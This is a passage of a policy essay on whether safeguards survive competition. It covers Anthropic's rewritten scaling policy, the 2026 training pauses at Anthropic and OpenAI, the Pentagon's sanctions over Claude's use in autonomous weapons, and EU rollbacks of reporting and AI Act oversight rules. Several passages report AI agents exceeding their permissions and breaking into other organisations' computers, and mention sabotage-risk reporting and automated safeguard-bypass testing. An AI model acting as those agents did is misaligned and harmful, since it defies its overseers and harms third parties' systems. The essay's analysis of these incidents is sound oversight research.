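Anthropic argues that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

This argument works only if a careful developer's presence removes more risk than its own models add. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that the condition holds. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a careless one adds four. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 5% to 4%. But its absence might make the careless developer more dangerous. The pause would still reduce the total risk if the careless developer's contribution rose to 4.5 points, but would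 increase it if that contribution rose to 5.5.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way safeguards might survive competition. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in these practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

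In explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that one company may be unable to provide some safeguards alone. It had implemented ASL-3 by itself at reasonable cost. But it cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company would not get that help just by waiting.

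The thresholds were also harder to use than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't use those results to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

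Williams and Freund point to another problem with the old thresholds. Crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had done so. Campbell's police departments similarly had a reason not to record complaints. A weaker promise might make Anthropic's reports more candid, although the company still writes them and decides what to leave out.

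### Did the promise fail when it became costly?

Critics give a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic kept the promise while doing so was easy and withdrew it when keeping it might soon require a sacrifice. PC Gamer wrote in a headline that the company had ditched its defining safety promise.

The timing gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the risk that its latest model might sabotage its work, which addressed some of the same issues.

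Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, the same month it first put the standard into effect. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that ASL-3 dealt with other dangers. That may be true, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard for those reasons or because it couldn't meet it.

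There is no public evidence that the old policy ever required a pause that Anthropic refused to make, which counts against the critics. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in anticipation of that situation. It published the rewritten policy during a dispute with the US Department of Defense over military use of its models, though its stated reasons don't mention the dispute.

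Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they regret losing the promise's effect on others, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and breaking a clear promise would have drawn public scrutiny. Publishing a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

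Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund also worry that some may use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own. They think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, for instance a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

Anthropic has met some of the nonbinding goals it now sets. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. It judged success by comparing the system with outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. This suggests that a public target can motivate a company, but Anthropic wanted to reach this goal anyway, and meeting it didn't require holding back a product.

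### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. If OpenAI kept these promises, it would never be the least careful developer, but how far it could lower its standards would depend partly on the safeguards of whichever developer was least careful.

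OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic's older exception could apply when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. According to InfoQ's Chinese report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI published a new framework for managing the safety of its models on 18 November 2026. It may have changed the clause then.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. In 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies had warned that they might not keep costly safeguards if their competitors went without them.

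A company can also weaken a promise by how it interprets the wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by leaving them out. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests hadn't found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

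OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company wrote the rule, tested the model and interpreted the result, so outsiders could do little more than argue about the rule's wording.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition always defeated costly safeguards, neither company should have slowed down later that year. Yet both did:

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Stated length |
|---|---|---|---|
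| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

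The first pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their developers allowed, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) both link Anthropic's first pause to incidents the company had disclosed in July. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (KTVU).

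OpenAI says its September pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's Turkish article *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. The article adds that it was unclear whether the pause had ended. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has quantified how much its decision set it back.

The clearest case is Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was transferring over 100 more, according to Mathur in *Anthropic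 pushes next AI model to January*.

Several factors limit how much the pause sets Anthropic back. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments will continue during the delay and make up for part of it. Anthropic had continued to release new models in the preceding months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, which makes a few weeks' delay easier to afford.

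Investors didn't punish the company either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $90 billion. A single morning's price can't show why investors bought, and some may have been responding to other news. But the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

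Amodei described the delay as voluntary. Anthropic had replaced its general promise to pause with a narrower one, and it did not invoke the narrower promise when it paused. The case is therefore better evidence of what the company was willing to do in late 2026 than of how well its written commitments work.

### Attempts to slow down together

Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to companies that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It wanted several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Quartz quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the temptation to cheat is enormous. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set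 the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Employees of AI companies also called for slower development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He proposed that AI companies give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, nearly the same access as employees so that they can check whether a company follows its safety rules. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

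On 29 September both companies joined four others in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports internal controls and outside auditors across the industry. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Embedded evaluators could give each company less reason to suspect the others of breaking a shared promise, but that depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. An evaluator whom the company can replace is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

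At the end of November, Amodei went further and proposed a law. It would let regulators block dangerous models and require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require. The difference roughly shows how much longer a wait the company will support if its rivals must observe it too.

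Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours. According to Webtekno, they proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve. They also argued that cautious companies need common standards to avoid falling behind. They didn't say who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. A developer could therefore stay under a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

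### Why the companies paused

One explanation is that the companies valued the safeguards enough to pay for them. Another is that public incidents and official inquiries meant the companies would bear a larger share of the harm themselves. The agents' victims could find out whose system had harmed them. In September a federal official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws.

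The summer's pauses came after the incidents, which fits the second explanation but also the first. The companies learned from the incidents that their agents could get around restrictions, and a developer that cared only about safety would have paused on learning this. Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs and disclosed them soon afterward, in July, so it's unclear from its response whether the discovery or the publicity mattered more.

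Google's case suggests that an incident isn't always enough to make a company pause training. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google doesn't appear to have announced a training pause, as its two rivals did. It may have fixed the problem quietly, or faced less pressure than OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

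The November delay is better evidence that Anthropic valued its safeguards, because Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. He wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. But the company was also under pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and that a coalition had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect its reputation for safety, because it uses that reputation to recruit.

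Some readers of the two companies' November essays doubted their motives. InfoQ quotes a commenter who accused both companies of wanting protection from Google, Chinese developers and freely available models. Rules that bind everyone would help a company that fears losing its lead, but they would also help one that can't keep its safeguards unless its competitors adopt them too. A call for regulation therefore doesn't show which motive a company has.

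Neither explanation takes account of what the rivals were doing. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Each company's pause probably hurt it less because its main rival was slowing down too. This resembles the game with two stable outcomes, in which both firms keep a safeguard or both drop it. If one company resumed at full speed, the other would have less reason to keep pausing.

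Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it did so after OpenAI had resumed full training, with no new incident and a falling share price, that would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic values the safeguard for its own sake.

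## Human review of weapons under military rivalry

Nine months before it chose to pause its training in November 2026, Anthropic defended a different safeguard. It refused to let the US Department of Defense, a customer, use its AI model, Claude, in weapons that kill without human review. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other suppliers from using Claude in their work for the military.

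### What waiting for a person costs

In war, waiting for a person to approve each decision may let the enemy act first. Suppose ten armed drones fly towards a base at 100 kilometres an hour, and the base detects them 1 kilometre away, which leaves the defenders 36 seconds. If an operator needs nine seconds to check each target before a gun may fire, she can approve four shots, and six drones get through. A gun that fires without approval might stop all ten.

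But suppose the gun's software also mistakes one friendly aircraft in a hundred for an enemy. If 500 friendly aircraft pass the base each month, the gun would fire on about five of them without her checks. The commander could let it fire by itself only during an attack, but then a person would judge only whether the base is under attack, not whether each target is an enemy.

Military rivalry can lead each side to cut human review in response to the other. If one side stops reviewing its attacks, the other has less time to respond and more reason to stop reviewing its defences. The case for skipping review is weaker for planned attacks, because a strike that officers chose hours ago can usually wait while someone rechecks the target.

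American officials worry about delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 30 September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He was announcing a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

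Two days before his speech, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that this order speeds up equipment approval but leaves the rules for using the equipment unchanged. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, so refusing is probably more work than approving.

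### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 has set the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The current version, published in January 2023, requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that the weapon has proved reliable under realistic conditions.

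The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but certain defensive systems that an operator supervises are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", which allows the department to drop the safeguard just when rivalry is most intense. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had yet had to go through the review, either because none had met the criteria or because officials had granted waivers.

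The 2023 version still seems to apply, although President Trump has ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no update appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

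Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Trump justifies the change partly by claiming in the memorandum that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gives no examples. The memorandum still requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Corrective action after an attack is a much weaker safeguard than approval before it.

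Redefining "autonomous weapon system" could change the policy as much as a new rule would, because a narrower definition could exempt a weapon from review without changing the rule on human judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update will matter only if it revises this definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree about what the term means. Congress could protect the rule better by putting it into law, which the department can't rewrite alone. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

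### The limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans, and only the limit on weapons protects human review of them.

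On 27 February, days after Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development, Trump and Hegseth announced sanctions against the company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in actions that day and on 3 March they designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

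Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this designation, which is more common for foreign adversaries. Yet the department also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court.

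Hours after the department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics cited in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* thought the agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If a supplier's terms only require the department to follow the law and its own policy, they protect human review only as well as Directive 3000.09 does.

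### How the courts ruled

The government had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged the sanctions in two courts. It won in one and has so far lost in the other:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law the government used | Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
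| First ruling | March: suspended the sanctions | April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Ruling in effect | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim". She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

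The appeals court's majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions. It held that the law before it didn't require a bad motive and was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorized.

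By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory offer updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

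The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic can still sell to other federal agencies and to contractors for other work. On 13 October it asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

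### Authority and reliability

The department's main argument is that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said this after the April ruling. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. A supplier that can block bad orders can also block good ones, and a commander who depends on Claude needs to know that it will work at the decisive moment.

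This argument is strong against a supplier that interferes during an operation, but weaker against one that states its limits before the government signs, because the government can still buy from somebody else. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic should lose other companies' business for refusing.

According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. This objection concerns Claude's present reliability, so better models could remove it. Neither side appears to have published an error rate for Claude in such a role. Being right about Claude's reliability would not by itself give Anthropic the right to decide how an army fights, but the government could still be wrong to use an unreliable weapon even if it has the authority to do so.

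At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box". The judges treated this unpredictability as a reason for the department to distrust the supplier, but it is also a good reason not to let a model operate a weapon without human review.

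During the conflict with Iran, the US military said that people made the final decisions when it used AI tools. If that is true, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have barely restricted the department at the time. The limit mattered more for the future, because the department can change its directive alone but needs the supplier's consent to change a contract.

### Who paid for the limits

Anthropic lost the $200 million contract, a small sum for a company that investors valued at around $1.3 trillion in November, but the designation also put its business with other contractors at risk. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though it had a reason to emphasize its losses. Defence contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude in military work, and some that depended on it faced disruption. The department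 had to replace a model it was already using.

The people an unreviewed weapon might attack by mistake have the most to lose from it, and they had no part in the negotiations. As in the complaints case, the supplier paid for the safeguard, and most of the benefit would have gone to people who weren't its customers.

OpenAI's willingness to sign made it easier for the department to do without Anthropic. But the department might still have rejected the limits if every supplier had insisted on them, because officials had moved against Anthropic before OpenAI announced its deal. The White House has since made a united refusal less likely to succeed. In a June memorandum, it ordered the national security agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors, which reduces each vendor's bargaining power.

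The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity, and another from several technology trade associations. Although rivals could gain from Anthropic's exclusion, they could also fear the same treatment.

Anthropic kept its limits, but they stopped protecting anyone from the Pentagon's weapons once the Pentagon stopped using Claude, because a supplier's limits apply only to its own products. Whether human review weakened in practice depends on the department and its remaining suppliers.

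Consumers seemed to reward Anthropic. Within days, its app rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts, which Axios presented as a sign that choosing competitive power over safety might not win customers. But a chart position only compares apps over a short period, and the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity. If the attention brought one million extra downloads and 3% of those users paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic would bring in $7.2 million. At that rate, it would need about 28 million extra downloads to bring in $200 million, and far more if many subscribers left after a month or two.

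### How a state can punish restraint

In a market, customers can punish a careful supplier only by buying elsewhere. A state can also order other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. In the two-firm game, where dropping the safeguard is worth $60 million, a $40 million government penalty for keeping it would mean that a firm had to bear more than 50% of the harm, up from 30%, for keeping the safeguard to be worthwhile. For a firm without rivals, the threshold would rise from 5% to 25%.

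The June memorandum makes such penalties more general. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that reads this before negotiating may never ask for a limit, in which case no public dispute would show that it had wanted one.

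Courts can restrain a government, and the race between two firms has no equivalent check. Lin's ruling removed the broader sanctions within months. But the September ruling shows that a court can accept that a supplier has good intentions and still let the government exclude that supplier.

A demand for "any lawful use" could be enough to remove a safeguard on moral optimization. In the imaginary city, the longer complaint form may be lawful. A supplier that let its system change the form only with an officer's approval would then be refusing a lawful use, and a government that treated that refusal as a security risk could stop other public contractors from buying the system.

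## European rules postponed for competitiveness

A government can pressure one supplier to drop a safeguard, but it can also require a safeguard of every firm in its market, so that no firm wins customers by going without it. The European Union (EU) passed such laws on company reporting about human rights and the environment, and on human oversight of risky AI systems. In 2026 it cut back the reporting laws and postponed the oversight rule before it applied to anyone.

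### What companies had to measure and prevent

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 comes closest to a law on moral indicators. It required large companies, and most smaller listed ones, to publish how they affect people and the environment and how environmental and social problems affect them. A company counted as large if it exceeded two of three limits, 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets. The first detailed standards, from July 2023, included the number of discrimination incidents and complaints among a company's own workers. An employer could lower that number by making it harder to complain, as the imaginary city did.

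An auditor had to give "limited assurance", meaning it had found no sign of serious errors. The European Commission could later have required "reasonable assurance", the stricter standard that auditors apply to financial accounts. As in Gujarat before its reform, the company chose and paid its auditor.

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive required action as well as measurement. Companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover had to look for harm to people and the environment in their own and their suppliers' operations, and try to prevent or end it. They also needed a complaints procedure and a climate plan, and victims could sue them under common EU rules. Lawmakers finalised the directive in May 2024 after two years of negotiation, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026).

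### What the first Omnibus package removed

Nine months later, on 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed to cut back both laws in a package of amendments called Omnibus I. By April, lawmakers had given two more years to companies that hadn't started reporting. The final text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), entered into force in March 2026.

| | Original laws | Final text |
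|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large companies and most smaller listed ones | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover |
| Audit of the reports | Limited assurance, with a possible move to reasonable assurance | Limited assurance only |
| Who must carry out due diligence | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
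| When due diligence starts | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Climate plan under the due diligence law | Compulsory | Repealed |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rules | National rules |

The new law also sets a uniform rule for the main steps of due diligence. This keeps EU countries from undercutting each other, but it stops them from setting stricter general rules on those steps. They can still go further on particular products or harms.

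The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the original proposal would exempt about 35,000 of the 45,000 companies that would have published reports, or some 80%. The exact number depends on how many subsidiaries let their parent company report for them. If all of them did, 22,984 of 30,673 companies would be exempt, and if none did, 62,849 of 76,556. The proposal exempted companies with up to 1,000 employees but had no €450 million limit, so the final law should exempt even more.

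The European Commission's *Simplification*, a web page that tracks the omnibus packages, estimates that changing the two laws will save €4.5 billion a year. Reporting accounts for €4.4 billion of this, according to the Commission estimate cited in ESG Today's *EU to Exempt 80% of Companies from CSRD Sustainability Reporting Requirements*. If all the reporting savings went to the 35,000 exempt companies, each would save an average of about €125,000 a year. The true average is lower, because the companies that still report will also save money under simpler standards.

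### Why a common rule still has rivals

Even if all its European competitors follow the same rules, a German pump maker still competes with American and Chinese firms for orders in Brazil. The EU can regulate those firms only if they do enough business in Europe, and it cannot make the United States or China pass similar laws. Relative to those two economies, the EU is therefore in the position of a single firm whose rivals may go without the safeguard.

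Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made this worry central to EU policy in his 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness. The final directive twice quotes his description of the sustainability rules as "a major source of regulatory burden". The European Commission also cites his argument that too much regulation can put EU companies at a disadvantage to those from "other blocs". Draghi considered the move to a low-carbon economy essential to Europe's long-term competitiveness, so he didn't oppose the laws' environmental aims.

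The recitals of the final directive, which give its reasons, don't mention the United States or China. But in a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU promised the United States it would try to keep the two directives from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. The Commission had proposed the cuts six months earlier, so the promise can't have prompted them, but it may have made lawmakers less willing to soften them.

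The direct cost of reporting seems too small to decide many export orders. The Commission cites a 2022 study that estimated the cost for about 49,000 companies at €1.9 billion a year, plus €2.6–3.9 billion for audits. That is roughly €92,000–118,000 per company, before set-up costs, and more than half of it is for audits. This is less than 0.03% of turnover for a company with €450 million in turnover. For one with €50 million, it is about 0.2% of turnover, or 4–5% of profit at a 5% profit margin, although smaller companies probably pay less than the average. The argument from competition is therefore stronger for the smaller companies that lawmakers exempted. But because the rules now cover only companies that exceed both the employee and turnover limits, a commodity trader with 900 employees and €2 billion in turnover is also exempt.

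Two details of the final text suggest that lawmakers weren't only trying to help European companies compete with foreign ones. Companies may now leave out information that would seriously harm their commercial position, but they can't claim such harm merely because foreign companies needn't report the same things. Lawmakers also tripled the amount a foreign group must sell in Europe before it has to report, from €150 million to €450 million, which exempts more foreign companies.

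### Whether the reports were worth their cost

Business representatives told the Commission that some required indicators did little to help companies make decisions and mattered little to investors. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the European Central Bank also warned that a rapid series of overlapping disclosure rules might deter sustainable investment instead of encouraging it. EU financial supervisors thought the complexity made the data less consistent and harder to use. Small suppliers, which the law exempted, still received long questionnaires from large customers that had to report. Under the final text, a supplier with up to 1,000 employees can refuse to answer questions that go beyond a short voluntary standard.

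The companies that still have to report tend to have the largest effects on people and the environment, so losing 80% of the reports probably means losing less than 80% of the useful information.

It was too early, however, to say how much anyone would use the reports. The first companies published theirs in 2025, the year the Commission proposed the cuts, and the due diligence law had not yet applied to anyone. Some respondents to the Commission's consultations asked it to wait for experience with the standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, records that the Commission considered urgent action necessary and set out its evidence and cost estimates in the staff document. There the Commission undertakes to quantify the savings but lists no similar estimate of the value of the lost information. Waiting would have given the Commission better evidence,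 but thousands more companies would have had to pay for reports to produce it.

The Commission had also promised to cut administrative costs by 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Cutting Red Tape, Preserving Standards* (2025), a brief from a German foundation, gives the overall target as €37.5 billion out of an estimated €150 billion a year. By the end of July 2026 the Commission counted more than €22 billion in yearly savings. Abolishing a required report adds to this total even if someone needed the report. The Commission says the cuts shouldn't undermine the aims of the laws, but the total doesn't measure whether they do, so it can improve for bad reasons, just as the city's complaint rate can.

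Factory workers in supply chains and people who live near the factories are most exposed to the loss, and many of them live outside Europe and can't vote there. EU countries must still guarantee full compensation when a company is liable under national law, but a victim's chance of winning now depends more on the country. The final text also caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whereas the original law required every country to set its maximum at 5% or more. For a company with a €2 billion turnover, the largest possible fine falls from at least €100 million to €60 million. Both changes reduce the share of the harm that a careless company can expect to pay for.

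The cuts also penalised companies that had prepared early. Suppose two companies with 700 employees each expected to report for the first time in 2026. One had spent €200,000 collecting data and the other had done nothing. Both are now exempt, and only the first has lost money. It may get some of that back if investors or customers want its figures, but fewer competitors will publish figures for comparison. The next time the EU passes a demanding law, both companies will have a reason to wait to see whether it lasts before preparing.

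### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Whoever oversees it must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design should also help that person stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

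Article 14 does not usually require a person to review a decision before it takes effect. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, Article 14 requires only that a person be able to intervene. An employer's software could reject thousands of job applicants while a trained employee looked at only a few of the decisions, although data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions.

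These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days before the first date. It postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The main reason given for the delay is that technical standards were late. A standard turns a general duty such as "effective oversight" into specifications that a company can build to and test against. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it might spend €500,000 on a control panel in 2026 and have to replace it when the standard appears in 2027. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original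 date could significantly increase costs.

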